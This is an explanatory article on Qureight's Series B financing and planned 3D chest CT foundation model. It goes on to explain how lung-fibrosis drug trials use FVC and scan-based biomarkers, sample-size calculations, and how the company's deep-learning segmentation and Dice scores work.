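# Qureight's $20 million financing and its AI foundation model of the chest

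## The financing, the company and the terms used

Qureight is a company in Cambridge, England, that analyses chest scans for drug companies running trials in lung and heart disease. On 29 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 million, about £15 million, in a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round of venture capital. Part of the money will pay for a general-purpose 3D AI model of the chest. Qureight plans to derive narrower models from it, each for one disease.

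Molten Ventures, a London-listed venture capital firm, led the round. Five existing shareholders also invested: Ascension, Guinness Ventures, Hargreave Hale AIM VCT, Meltwind and XTX Ventures. Inga Deakin, a partner at Molten, and Anna Salim of Hargreave Hale joined the board with the deal, according to the company's press release (One Nucleus, 2026). Qureight did not disclose its valuation or the size of the stake the investors bought.

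### The terms

A CT scan is a 3D X-ray image of the body. The scanner takes X-ray readings from many angles, and a computer turns them into a stack of thin slices. For scarred lungs, doctors use high-resolution CT (HRCT), whose slices are thin enough to show fine detail in the lung tissue.

Most of Qureight's work so far concerns lung scarring, or fibrosis. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a fatal disease in which the lungs progressively scar. "Idiopathic" means the cause is unknown. Doctors prescribe drugs called antifibrotics to slow the scarring.

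Scarred lungs are stiff and hold less air, so the usual way to follow IPF is to measure forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC falls as the disease advances, and it should fall more slowly in patients taking a drug that works.

An endpoint is what a trial measures to judge a drug. The primary endpoint decides whether the trial succeeds, while secondary and exploratory endpoints add evidence. AURORA, an IPF trial for which the drug developer Calluna hired Qureight, gives an idea of how endpoints are usually arranged. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that Calluna planned to enrol 150 people at more than 50 sites and give each seven monthly infusions, with three patients on the drug, CAL101, for every two on placebo. The primary endpoint is FVC compared with the patient's starting value, and it does not use CT scans.

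Using a scan as evidence in a trial like this requires turning it into a number. An imaging biomarker is a number that software computes from the scan and that tracks the disease, such as the volume of scarred lung. If each patient is scanned at the start and end of the trial, the drug company can compare the change on the drug with the change on placebo, much as it does with FVC.

Drug companies hire contract research organisations (CROs) to do much of the work of running their trials. An imaging CRO collects the scans from the hospitals in the trial, checks that they are usable and analyses them.

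A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. For Qureight, the data would be chest scans, and one task might be measuring the airways of people with asthma.

### What Qureight sells and what it plans to build

Qureight has three products. As an imaging contract research organization (CRO), it handles scans from trial sites around the world and supports decisions about which patients can enter a trial. The Next Web's *This Cambridge startup is building a ‘foundation model’ for the chest* reports that these decisions take 48 hours, down from about two weeks. Its AI software computes imaging biomarkers for separate parts of the lung, such as the airways and the blood vessels. Its data science work includes synthetic control arms, which are comparison groups assembled from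 past patients' data so that a trial needs fewer patients on placebo, or none.

The new money is for all three and for more sales staff, but the main project is what the company calls an AI imaging laboratory, which will house the foundation model. The laboratory seems to consist mostly of people and software. On 19 August 2026 Qureight announced an office in Holborn, central London, where many of its new machine-learning engineers and data scientists will work on the model, according to Cambridge Network's *Qureight expands with addition of second site, to accommodate rapid growth* (2026). The August announcement makes clear that Qureight was still developing the model, though the July one could be read to mean that it already existed. The company did not give the number of scans the model will train on, a completion date or the model's share of the $20 million in either announcement.

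Qureight lists four diseases for the models to come:

- asthma
- pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs
- bronchiectasis, in which the airways become permanently widened
- drug-induced lung toxicity, meaning lung damage as a side effect of a medicine

The Next Web lists lung cancer where Qureight lists drug toxicity. Qureight's list is the safer one to use, since the company repeated its own list of four in August and again left out lung cancer. If The Next Web made a mistake, it is an understandable one. EU-Startups' *Cambridge-based Qureight raises €8 million Series A to accelerate drug development* (2024) reported that the company planned to use its previous round to move into lung cancer. Two of the current four were already planned in 2022, when Startups Magazine quoted Alessandro Ruggiero, then Qureight's chief scientific officer, naming pulmonary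 hypertension and the adverse effects of drugs in lung cancer patients as the company's "next targets".

It is also a little unclear whether bronchiectasis and pulmonary hypertension are new areas for Qureight. In *Accelerating the future of lung disease trials*, Molten's account of the investment, Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer list both diseases among the areas the platform already covers and, a few paragraphs later, among those it will enter. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but perhaps Qureight already handles scans for trials in these diseases and lacks full AI models for them.

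Some details of the deal come only from press coverage. The Next Web reported that Qureight had approached Molten two years earlier and been turned down. It also reported that this time three investors sent term sheets (written offers setting out the terms of an investment) within six weeks, and that Qureight rejected American offers to keep the round with a London fund. The most important technical claim, that Qureight can build a disease model in one or two months from the foundation model, compared with about a year from scratch, also comes from The Next Web. The press release says only that the foundation model will significantly reduce the time and data that each new model needs. Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer repeat that wording and mention neither the earlier refusal nor any rival offers. The press account may still be right, and much of it sounds like what a founder would tell a reporter,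 but the one-to-two-month figure is at best a company estimate reported second-hand.

### The company before the round

Muhunthan Thillai, the chief executive, is a chest physician who still sees patients. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Venturing forth* (2022), he traced the company to a request for a second opinion on a patient with a complicated lung disease at another hospital. The Next Web, presumably describing the same case, reports that he could not read a CT scan with confidence.

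Most accounts say Thillai founded Qureight with Ruggiero, a radiologist, in 2018. Vestbee's *Qureight raises $20M to scale AI-powered imaging platform for faster clinical trials* (2026) instead names Sam Koshy as his co-founder and gives the year as 2019. Legally, the company dates from 2018, since Companies House's *Company Overview for QUREIGHT LIMITED (11132399)* gives 4 January 2018 as the date of incorporation. The later date may come from Thillai himself, who said in April 2022 that it had all started three years before. The 2022 coverage deserves more weight on the co-founder, because Ruggiero was then working at the company and one of its investors publicly described him as a co-founder. Koshy may have had an early role that the other accounts leave out.

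Qureight was a data company when Playfair Capital led its £1.5 million seed round in February 2022. UKTN's *Qureight raises £1.5m funding to curate complex disease data* (2022) described a cloud service that put patient data on complex diseases into a form researchers could use. Scans were one of several kinds of data it handled. PharmaTimes' *AstraZeneca links up with Qureight on lung disease research* (2023) reported a multi-year agreement in July 2023, under which AstraZeneca would use Qureight's platform and AI models to study how patients with complex lung diseases might respond to new drugs. In Cambridge Network's *Qureight collaborates with AstraZeneca on lung disease research*, Maria Belvisi, who led AstraZeneca's early respiratory research, said she hoped the work would help to create new endpoints and to choose patients for IPF trials. The two companies had presented joint research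 in May 2023 on predicting which IPF patients would die within 12 months.

The Series A followed in April 2024, led by Hargreave Hale AIM VCT. Reports gave the amount as €8 million, £6.8 million or $8.5 million, the same sum in different currencies. Simon Walsh, a chest radiologist who had been a clinician scientist at Imperial College London, joined as chief scientific officer. BusinessCloud reported at the time that Qureight had data contracts across the National Health Service in England and could collect CT scans directly from hospitals during a trial. That access matters for the current plan because a foundation model of the chest needs many scans.

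By 2026 Qureight was calling itself an imaging company and an imaging CRO. Its Series B press release names no clients, but The Next Web lists AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb, and UKTN's *Qureight closes £15m round to scale AI imaging platform* adds Vicore Pharma. Smaller drug developers have also brought Qureight into individual trials. Besides Calluna, they include Rein Therapeutics, which planned in 2025 to use Qureight's software in a phase 2 trial, and Mediar Therapeutics, which chose Qureight in 2026 for a phase 2 trial in systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that often scars the lungs.

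Qureight says its staff grew from 15 to 60 in the two years to August 2026. The Next Web reported in July that the company meant to double its workforce to 100 by December, which would imply about 50 people at the time of the deal. The two figures are roughly consistent if Qureight hired quickly that summer, but it still needed to hire 40 more people in four months to meet its target.

Tech.eu puts the total Qureight has raised at over €27 million. Simplify's *Qureight*, a profile on a jobs site that also gathers press coverage, gives $31.1 million, which is about the same amount. The exact figure depends slightly on what is counted, but the announced investments add up to about the same total: the seed round, the Series A, the Series B and a further £500,000 of seed money from CMS Ventures. Nordic 9's *Qureight raises £500K from CMS Ventures* reported that last investment.

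That total may not include £2 million of new shares that Qureight issued on 31 March 2026, four months before the announcement. Hagen Hoferichter found the share issue in the company's public filings, in an analysis that Simplify reproduces. The shares could be an early instalment of the Series B or a separate investment, and the filings do not show which. If the company were sold, the holders of these shares would get their money back before older classes of investor got anything. Hoferichter also found four registrations of security in favour of HSBC Innovation Banking, two from February and two from June 2026. These give the bank a claim on company assets if Qureight fails to repay what it owes, though how much it has borrowed, if anything, is not public. Start-ups often combine bank lending with venture capital, and Hoferichter did not take the filings as a sign of distress.

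### The size of the market

In the press release, Thillai cited a forecast that lung and heart trials will be a $27.5 billion market by 2030, growing 6.9% a year "over the next six years". He named no source, and coverage of the deal repeats the $27.5 billion figure. Six years of growth ending in 2030 would have started in 2024, so the forecast was probably about two years old when he used it.

More importantly, the figure appears to cover the whole cost of running trials, and scans are a small part of that. In 2024 Qureight used a narrower figure, which EU-Startups reported as a $6.8 billion market for analysing trial images and curating data in lung and heart disease. Even this looks high next to an estimate from the research firm Mordor Intelligence, quoted in an article on Simplify. Mordor valued the whole clinical trial imaging market at $1.32 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach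 $2.04 billion by 2031. Some of the gap may arise because Qureight's figure includes data curation, which is a separate service from imaging. Still, Mordor's estimate is probably the closest of the three to Qureight's current business, which is mainly handling and measuring scans for drug companies.

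## Why lung drug trials take years and where scans enter them

Finding patients takes up most of the time in a lung drug trial. PROPEL-IPF, a phase 2 trial of a pill called PIPE-791, is a useful example because its timetable is public and one of its secondary endpoints, Fibr8, is a scan measurement from Qureight. A phase 2 trial tests whether a drug seems to work and at what dose, before the larger phase 3 trials that regulators usually want.

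### The timetable of PROPEL-IPF

Contineum Therapeutics, the San Diego company developing the drug, plans to enrol about 324 people with IPF and treat each for 26 weeks. The primary endpoint is the change in FVC over those weeks. A third of the patients will get a placebo and the rest will get 1 mg or 3 mg of the drug, and neither patients nor doctors will know who takes which, according to the Health Research Authority's *PIPE-791 in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. Including screening and follow-up, each patient spends up to 36 weeks in the trial, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study to Evaluate the Efficacy, Safety, and Tolerability of PIPE 791*.

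The trial as a whole takes far longer. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes registry entries, the first participant enrolled on 8 January 2026, and the last measurement for the primary endpoint is expected on 1 May 2028, about 121 weeks later. The last patient to join needs 26 weeks of treatment, which leaves about 95 weeks for recruitment, almost four-fifths of the total.

Recruitment is slow because IPF is rare and the entry rules are strict. Contineum plans to use about 150 hospitals and clinics, so each site needs only about two patients, or one every ten months. Sites also open gradually. A British ethics committee approved the trial on 12 February 2026, after the first participant had enrolled elsewhere. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, which seems to date from about April, shows two active sites, and BiopharmaWatch listed 19 by 8 June.

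To finish on time, Contineum needs about 15 new patients a month on average. Two similar trials managed about 10. The trial reported in *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* (Okuda, Nishioka and colleagues, 2026) took 25 months to enrol 243 patients at 41 Japanese sites. The other trial, WISPer, began in May 2025 with a target of 164 patients, according to PlainTrial, and Mediar Therapeutics (2026) announced on 7 October 2026 that it was full. PROPEL-IPF will have more sites than the Japanese trial, but it has a lot of competition. BioCentury counted at least 20 therapies in phase 2 trials for IPF in *A pulmonary fibrosis proof-of-concept wave puts antifibrotic progress within reach* (2026). May 2028 therefore looks possible but a little optimistic.

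### Small effects and a noisy measure

Contineum needs hundreds of patients because the benefit it hopes to find is small compared with the variation between patients. The ELEVATE-IPF trial gives an idea of how large such a benefit might be. It tested deupirfenidone, a chemically modified version of an existing antifibrotic, in 257 patients split evenly between two doses of the new drug, the existing drug and placebo. According to ReachMD's *ELEVATE-IPF* (2026), FVC fell by an average of 112.5 mL over 26 weeks on placebo and 21.5 mL on the higher dose. The difference was 91 mL, about six tablespoons of air, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 170 mL. The primary analysis, which pooled the two doses, found a difference of 62 mL.

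A single FVC test can easily be off by that much. The patient has to breathe in fully, then blow into a spirometer as hard and for as long as possible. The result depends on the patient's effort and how well the staff coach them, and a cough, which is common in IPF, can cut the blow short. Under the usual technical standards, a session is acceptable if the two best blows agree to within 150 mL.

Equipment and staff also differ between sites. Okuda and colleagues dealt with this by having the trial's sponsor supply the spirometers and central reviewers check the results. Imaging CROs do something similar for scans.

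Early results from RENEW, a phase 2 trial run by Qureight's customer Rein Therapeutics, show how much changes in FVC vary between patients. McCrear (2026) reported in *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF* that after 12 weeks, FVC had risen in eight of the first 24 patients and fallen by more than 5.7% in five. Rein had not yet revealed who was on the drug, so some of the rises may be real benefits. Some of the falls are probably real too, because IPF advances much faster in some people than in others. More precise measurements from scans can remove measurement error but not these true differences between patients.

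Another weakness of FVC is that a drug can slow its decline without clearly changing what happens to patients. Oldham, Azuma and colleagues (2026), in *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, followed 1,177 patients in the phase 3 trial FIBRONEER-IPF. After 76 weeks, patients on the higher dose of nerandomilast had lost 124 mL less FVC than those on placebo. But 23.7% of them had died, been admitted to hospital for a respiratory cause or had a sudden worsening of the disease, compared with 26.2% on placebo, and there was essentially no difference after statistical adjustment. Fewer patients died on the higher dose (6.6% against 10.7%), though this could be due to chance. Kulkarni, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the status quo for therapeutic clinical trials*, describe growing interest in endpoints that measure how patients feel, function and survive.

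### The drugs patients already take

As of late 2026, three oral antifibrotics are approved for IPF: nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast. British regulators approved nerandomilast, the newest, in July (Everson, 2026, *Boehringer Ingelheim’s Jascayd approved by MHRA for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reviewing a fourth drug, inhaled treprostinil, and should finish in late April 2027 (McCrear, 2026, *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF*).

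These drugs make it harder to show that a new one works, because they leave less decline to prevent. In the trial by Okuda and colleagues, IPF patients who stayed on nintedanib or pirfenidone lost 64 mL in 26 weeks, against 112.5 mL for the placebo group in ELEVATE-IPF. A new drug that halved the remaining decline would prevent 56 mL of loss in patients like the ELEVATE-IPF placebo group and 32 mL in patients like Okuda's. Detecting the smaller effect takes about three times as many patients. The comparison is rough, since Okuda's patients had been getting worse despite treatment. But the problem is common, because 78% of the patients in FIBRONEER-IPF were already on an older antifibrotic.

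The older drugs can also interfere with the new one. Pirfenidone cut the amount of nerandomilast in patients' blood by about half, and the lower dose of nerandomilast did not work in people taking both drugs.

Developers can avoid all this by excluding treated patients, but then they have fewer people to recruit from. PureTech, which makes deupirfenidone, is excluding them from its next trial, where even one earlier dose of pirfenidone rules a person out, according to TrialX. That trial started in April 2026, and its primary completion is expected in June 2029, according to Syfrah. Contineum, by contrast, allows patients to take nintedanib or pirfenidone, but not both. Its entry rules do not mention nerandomilast, so people taking that drug presumably cannot join, and the pool of patients may shrink as more doctors prescribe it.

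### How many patients a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of patients per group and δ is the difference between drug and placebo that the trial should be able to detect. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the change in FVC varies from patient to patient. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

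A reasonable value for σ over 26 weeks is about 227 mL, which is what the confidence interval in ELEVATE-IPF implies if each group had 64 patients. Okuda and colleagues assumed 200 mL when they planned their trial, and their results imply 220 to 230 mL. With three equal groups, PROPEL-IPF will have 108 patients in each, and the formula can be turned round to find the smallest difference it can reliably detect:

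δ = 227 × √(15.68/108) ≈ 86 mL

So PROPEL-IPF should be able to detect a benefit as large as that of the higher dose in ELEVATE-IPF, but not a much smaller one. Pooling the two dose groups would lower the detection threshold to about 75 mL, but patients may want a drug with a smaller benefit than that. Inhaled treprostinil had a benefit of 112 mL over 52 weeks in its phase 3 trials. If half of that benefit had appeared by week 26, a trial would need about 260 patients per group to detect the 56 mL difference reliably. Trials also need to enroll extra patients to allow for dropouts. Okuda and colleagues added 10%, and in ELEVATE-IPF a fifth of the placebo group stopped treatment early.

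Trials this close to the limit can give confusing results. In a phase 3 trial, admilparant, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that acts on the same receptor as PIPE-791, significantly slowed the loss of FVC at 60 mg but not at 120 mg (Gardner, 2026, *Bristol Myers dips on ‘confounding’ lung drug results*). There may be a biological reason, but chance is also a reasonable explanation. If two doses work equally well and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, it will detect one and miss the other roughly a quarter of the time.

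Because σ is squared in the formula, halving it cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. PROPEL-IPF would then need 27 patients per group instead of 108. This is the main statistical argument for measuring scans as well as breath. Scan measurements have different units, so to get the same reduction, the scatter must be half as large relative to the drug's effect.

### What happens to a scan

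Before treatment starts in PROPEL-IPF, every candidate needs a high-resolution CT scan, and a central reader has to confirm that it shows usual interstitial pneumonia, the pattern of scarring typical of IPF. Without that check, patients with other lung diseases could enter the trial and add to the variation in results.

The imaging work begins before any patient has a scan. A Qureight job advert lists evaluating trial sites, training their staff and checking that their scanners are suitable. The trial also needs a scanning protocol. FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018) recommends deciding in advance how the patient should lie, how much of the body to scan and which scanner settings to use, and putting longer instructions in an imaging charter. The guidance is not binding and concerns trials whose primary endpoint comes from scans, so a trial like PROPEL-IPF can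 be less strict.

After the scan, the hospital removes the patient's name and other identifying details and sends the images to the imaging CRO. Some hospitals have a dedicated office for this, such as the University of Chicago's HIRO, which also offers to fill in the sponsor's forms (*Services*). The manager of an imaging laboratory in Cincinnati told Imaging Technology News that requesting, burning, posting and checking discs used to take two to three months, and that uploading to the cloud cut this to a few days.

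The CRO then checks whether the scan is usable. A scan may miss the bottom of the lungs, or the patient may have moved or failed to breathe in fully. The FDA wants these faults found promptly because the patient may need another scan. If the scan is usable, a radiologist reads it and the CRO tells the site whether the patient meets the scan criteria.

In trials that measure change, later scans go through most of the same steps. The site should use the same settings each time, and a mid-trial scanner upgrade can be a problem. The FDA expects readers not to know which treatment a patient is receiving, and in some diseases they should not know the scan date either. Speed matters less at this stage, and readers can sometimes work through the scans in batches.

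### What a 48-hour decision could save

The cut from two weeks to 48 hours that The Next Web reported is in the time it takes to decide whether a patient can join a trial. In its press release, Qureight (2026) promises "rapid site onboarding and patient inclusion decisions" but gives no figure. It is unclear whether the 48 hours start when the patient has the scan or when Qureight receives it, and those could be days apart.

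The number is believable because WorldCare Clinical, another imaging company, advertises safety reviews within 24 hours of receiving a scan. A safety review is a different task from confirming a pattern of scarring, but both need a trained reader, so Qureight's speed is probably not unique.

If the claim is right, each patient waits 12 days less, which is about 5% of the 36 weeks a patient may spend in PROPEL-IPF. These savings do not add up across 324 patients, because sites screen many people at the same time. The trial ends when the last patient finishes, so it would end about 12 days earlier, shortening it by 1.4%. This assumes the scan is the slowest part of screening, because a faster reading saves no time if the site is still waiting for other test results.

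The indirect effects could be larger. During a two-week wait, a patient might lose interest, choose another trial or suddenly get worse, which is a reason for exclusion from PROPEL-IPF. If faster decisions meant sites enrolled patients 5% faster, recruitment would take about four and a half weeks less. The 5% is illustrative, since Qureight has not published figures on how many patients its service keeps in trials. Faster site set-up could also help in the early months, though ethics approvals would still take time.

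| Change to PROPEL-IPF | Weeks saved out of 121 | Share of the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Scan decision in 2 days instead of 14 | 1.7 | 1.4% |
| Enrolment 5% faster | 4.5 | 4% |
| Half the scatter, so a quarter of the patients | 71 | 59% |

The last row assumes that a smaller trial recruits patients at the same average pace. In practice the saving would be smaller, because recruitment is slowest in the first months and regulators want enough patients to judge a drug's safety. A smaller placebo group would also shorten recruitment. Still, Qureight could save drug companies far more time with a better measurement than by reading scans faster, provided they can rely on that measurement in place of FVC.

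## How a CT scan becomes a measurement of lung disease

A CT scan is stored as a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each number measures how strongly the tissue in one cell of the grid, or voxel, absorbs X-rays. On the usual scale, Hounsfield units, air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung is mostly air, so it looks dark, while scar, blood vessels and airway walls are denser and look brighter. To measure a structure, software first has to decide which voxels belong to it, a step called segmentation, which is the hard part. It then adds up the volume of those voxels.

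Software has to use shape, texture and position, as well as brightness, to identify which voxels are scar. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated CT-Based Quantification of Pulmonary Fibrosis Using Deep Learning-Based Lung Segmentation* that any fixed range of brightness excluded real scar near the edge of the lung and included blood vessels.

### Qureight's five measurements

Qureight sells five measurements. Mediar's trial in systemic sclerosis will use all of them, according to Qureight (2026):

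- Lung8 measures the volume of the lungs.
- Air8 measures the airways. Scar tissue pulls on them and widens them, so their volume can rise as fibrosis advances.
- Vascul8 measures the blood vessels.
- Fibr8 measures scarred lung.
- Glass8 assesses what Qureight calls inflammatory signal.

The name Glass8 presumably refers to ground-glass opacity, a faint haze on the scan that often means inflammation but can also mean fine scarring. The Taiwanese scoring protocol that Cheng and colleagues automated counts haze as part of the disease when the airways running through it are stretched. A decrease in haze therefore does not always mean that inflammation has decreased.

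*Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Computed Tomography Scans Predicts Disease Progression and Mortality* (Thillai, Oldham and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how such measurements work. It covers lung, airway, vessel and fibrosis volumes but not haze, so it has no counterpart to Glass8. The paper doesn't use the product names, but *From pixels to prognosis*, a review by de la Orden Kett Morais, Felder and Walsh (2024), connects it to Fibr8 and Vascul8 by tying Qureight's fibrosis and vessel volumes to research on the same patients. The first paper's lung and airway measurements are probably early versions of Lung8 and Air8, since they cover the same things and come from the same company. Qureight may have changed the software since the paper was published.

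The paper also comes largely from people with a stake in the result. Thillai runs Qureight, Ruggiero co-founded it, and several other authors, including Belvisi, worked at its partner AstraZeneca.

### Training the software

Two radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience reading IPF scans, first outlined structures by hand. For fibrosis, they marked reticulation (a net of fine lines) and honeycombing (clusters of small, thick-walled cysts). They traced the airways from the windpipe to the last branches they could see.

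These outlines trained a first model, which then drafted outlines on new scans. The radiologists corrected the drafts, and the team retrained the model after every 20 to 30 corrections. Correcting a draft is much faster than drawing one from scratch, and the drafts should improve with each round. But a radiologist who starts from the model's outline may leave doubtful parts unchanged, which would carry the model's biases into its own training data.

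The fibrosis and airway models are both 3D U-Nets, a type of neural network named after the U shape of its diagram. The first half, the encoder, passes small filters over the scan. Each filter multiplies a block of neighbouring voxels by a set of weights and adds up the results, so it responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge. The encoder then shrinks the grid and repeats the process. After several rounds, each remaining point summarises a large region, which helps the network recognise features such as a patch of honeycombing at the base of the lung. Shrinking the grid also removes fine detail.

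The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid step by step to its original size. At each size, skip connections copy the encoder's more detailed grid to the decoder, so it can combine the wide view with the exact position of the edges. The network outputs a probability for each voxel, and voxels with a probability above a cut-off count as scar or airway. During training, a program compares this output with the radiologists' outline and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

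To measure fibrosis, Thillai and colleagues first converted every scan to a resolution of 1.4 mm. If the voxels are cubes, about 36,000 of them make up 0.1 litres of scar. The team used an existing open-source model to measure lung volumes and remove everything outside the lungs, including the windpipe and main airways.

The team didn't need outlines of the vessels because it found them with a Frangi filter, a formula from 1998. At each voxel, the filter measures how brightness curves in three perpendicular directions. A vessel is a bright tube, so brightness drops sharply in the two directions across it and hardly changes along it. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has two large negative eigenvalues and one near zero. The filter repeats the test at several scales to find both thin and thick vessels. In IPF, fine scar lines can also look like thin tubes, so the filter may pick them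 up as vessels.

The filter may not have been the whole method, since the paper's discussion section lists the vessel model among the 3D neural networks. The two can be combined, as in the commercial software AVIEW, which finds vessels with a 3D U-Net and then refines them with a Frangi-type filter (Rea, Sanduzzi Zamparelli and colleagues, 2026, *Absolute and lung volume-normalized deep learning-derived pulmonary vascular measures*). Perhaps Qureight moved from one approach to the other while the paper was in preparation. It now calls Vascul8 a deep-learning model and has since reported a study of it in pulmonary hypertension (Qureight, 2025).

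### Results in the PROFILE patients

The scans came from PROFILE, a British study that began following people with IPF before antifibrotics were in wide use. They are valuable because they show the disease without treatment. Thillai and colleagues split the patients in half by recruitment date to see whether findings in the first half held in the second. They then repeated the survival analysis in 195 patients from Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, many of whom were taking antifibrotics.

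Lung volume had a correlation of 0.82 with FVC, which means it accounts for about two-thirds (0.82 squared) of the variation in FVC between patients. The correlation might have been higher if patients had done the breathing test on the day of the scan, but the two could be up to 180 days apart. None of the other volumes correlated strongly with FVC. The authors suggest that these volumes capture something about the disease that breathing tests miss. Another possible reason is that the volumes are in litres, so they depend partly on body size. A tall person has more lung, more vessels and a higher FVC, which could hide a link between disease and reduced FVC.

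Within five years, 62% of the PROFILE patients had died. The table's hazard ratios for death are adjusted for GAP stage, a standard severity score that combines gender, age and lung function. The average volumes are for the first half of the patients, and the typical spread is the rounded standard deviation.

| Measurement | Average volume | Typical spread | Hazard ratio per 0.1 L | Hazard ratio per typical spread |
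|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis | 0.63 L | 0.3 L | 1.17 | 1.6 |
| Vessels | 0.27 L | 0.1 L | 1.37 | 1.4 |
| Lungs | 4.02 L | 1.1 L | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Airways | 0.02 L | 0.01 L | 3.74 | 1.1 |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. Hazard ratios multiply, so 0.3 L of extra scar gives a ratio of 1.17 × 1.17 × 1.17, or about 1.6 (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 1.8). A patient with 0.3 L more scar than another at the same GAP stage therefore has a death rate about 60% higher. The calculation assumes that each extra 0.1 L multiplies the death rate by the same factor, however much scar the patient already has.

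On this common scale, fibrosis is the strongest of the four measurements. The airway figure of 3.74 looks large only because 0.1 L is five times the average airway volume. *Qureight calls for fibrosis burden to lead imaging biomarkers* (Pinching, 2026) reports that the company now wants fibrosis to become the main structural measurement in antifibrotic trials.

Fibrosis predicted death less strongly in the Cambridge patients than in PROFILE. The unadjusted hazard ratio per 0.3 L of scar was about 1.4 in Cambridge and 1.8 in both halves of PROFILE. Treatment may explain the difference, since a drug that slows scarring should weaken the link between the scar a patient has today and survival five years later. Patients in current trials are more like the Cambridge group.

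For drug trials, change over time matters more than a single scan. In 134 PROFILE patients with a second scan 6 to 24 months after the first, lung volume fell by 8.9% a year and fibrosis volume rose by 13.2%. Vessel volume did not change significantly, and the statistical model did not work for airways. Patients whose fibrosis had increased died at 2.2 times the rate of the others, and those whose lungs had shrunk died at 3.4 times the rate. These results are encouraging but exploratory. The second scans were part of routine care, and doctors may have ordered more of them for patients who were getting worse.

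The paper is inconsistent about the number of PROFILE patients, which is 446 in the abstract and 426 in the text. The whole group probably had 446, because the 277 reported deaths are 62.1% of that number. The 426 may leave out patients who lacked the data for the adjusted analysis. The paper also has two hazard ratios for airways, 5.41 in the text and 3.74 in the table. These become 1.18 and 1.14 per 0.01 L, which is a more realistic difference between patients, so the mismatch matters less than it seems to.

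The airway results are the least reliable. The text describes airway volume as a predictor of survival in both halves of PROFILE, but the table shows no clear link in the first half (hazard ratio 1.90, confidence interval 0.46 to 7.82). Average airway volume was also more than three times as large in Cambridge as in PROFILE, though lung, vessel and scar volumes were similar. This difference probably comes from the measurement rather than the patients.

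The paper gives two success rates, 97.8% and 99.3%, which probably don't conflict. The first seems to count scans on which all four measurements worked, and the second seems to count individual measurements. If each measurement works 99.3% of the time, all four would work on about 97% of scans.

### What a Dice score of 0.90 allows

To check the two U-Nets, Thillai and colleagues compared their output with the radiologists' outlines on scans that had played no part in training. They used the Dice score:

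D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the volume the software marked, |B| is the volume the radiologists marked, and |A ∩ B| is the volume they both marked. The score is 1 if the two outlines are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The airway model scored 0.93 on average and the fibrosis model 0.90.

These are good scores, but a Dice score measures overlap, while a drug trial needs the right volume. Suppose the software's outline lies entirely inside the radiologists'. The overlap is then just |A|, and the formula rearranges to

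|A| / |B| = D / (2 − D) = 0.90 / 1.10 ≈ 0.82

So a score of 0.90 could mean that the measured volume is 18% too small, which is more than the 13.2% by which fibrosis grew in a year. It could also mean no volume error, if the software's outline is the right size but slightly out of place. Scores also varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For a scan one standard deviation below average, at 0.79, the measured volume could be 35% too small.

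If software makes the same error on both of a patient's scans, the error partly cancels when the scans are compared. For example, if a patient's scar grows from 0.63 L to 0.71 L, software that always misses 18% of the scar will measure 0.52 L and then 0.58 L. It will still show growth of about 13%, but will understate the growth in litres by 18%. The error also won't cancel if it changes with the disease, for example if the software finds honeycombing more easily than the fine lines that come before it.

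The radiologists' outlines are not a perfect standard either. *Towards the adoption of quantitative computed tomography* (Walsh, De Backer and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of an agreed reference for training as one of the main obstacles in the field. Experts often disagree about these scans, and the test outlines came from the same two radiologists who had trained the models. A high Dice score therefore shows that the software's outlines closely match those two radiologists' outlines.

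Software can look more accurate than it is when experts check it by correcting its output. Cheng and colleagues had an expert review 1,164 automatic scores that were visible on the screen. The expert left 83% of them unchanged, and the researchers note that this inflated the overall agreement, which was 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.889 among the scores the expert changed.

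### Breath, scanner settings and slice thickness

A Dice score comes from a single scan, so it cannot show whether a second scan of the same patient would give the same measurement. The largest source of variation in lung volume is how deeply the patient breathes in. Radiographers ask patients to breathe in fully and hold it, but the depth of that breath still differs from scan to scan.

*The repeatability of computed tomography lung volume measurements* compared two scans, up to a year apart, in 100 patients with restrictive lung disease, the group of conditions that includes fibrosis. The repeatability coefficient was 800 mL, meaning 95% of repeat measurements should fall within 800 mL of each other. A PROFILE patient with average lungs would lose about 360 mL in a year at the 8.9% annual rate. A single pair of scans is therefore weak evidence of how one person's lung volume has changed,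 although some of the 800 mL may be real change over the year.

Another paper, *Automatic quantitative computed tomography measurement of longitudinal lung volume loss*, argues that ordinary full-breath scans are good enough for following such patients, because stiff lungs vary less from breath to breath. The repeatability figures support this only weakly, since variation within a person was 9.0% of lung volume in restrictive disease and 9.7% in healthy people. The diseased lungs varied less in millilitres mainly because they were smaller.

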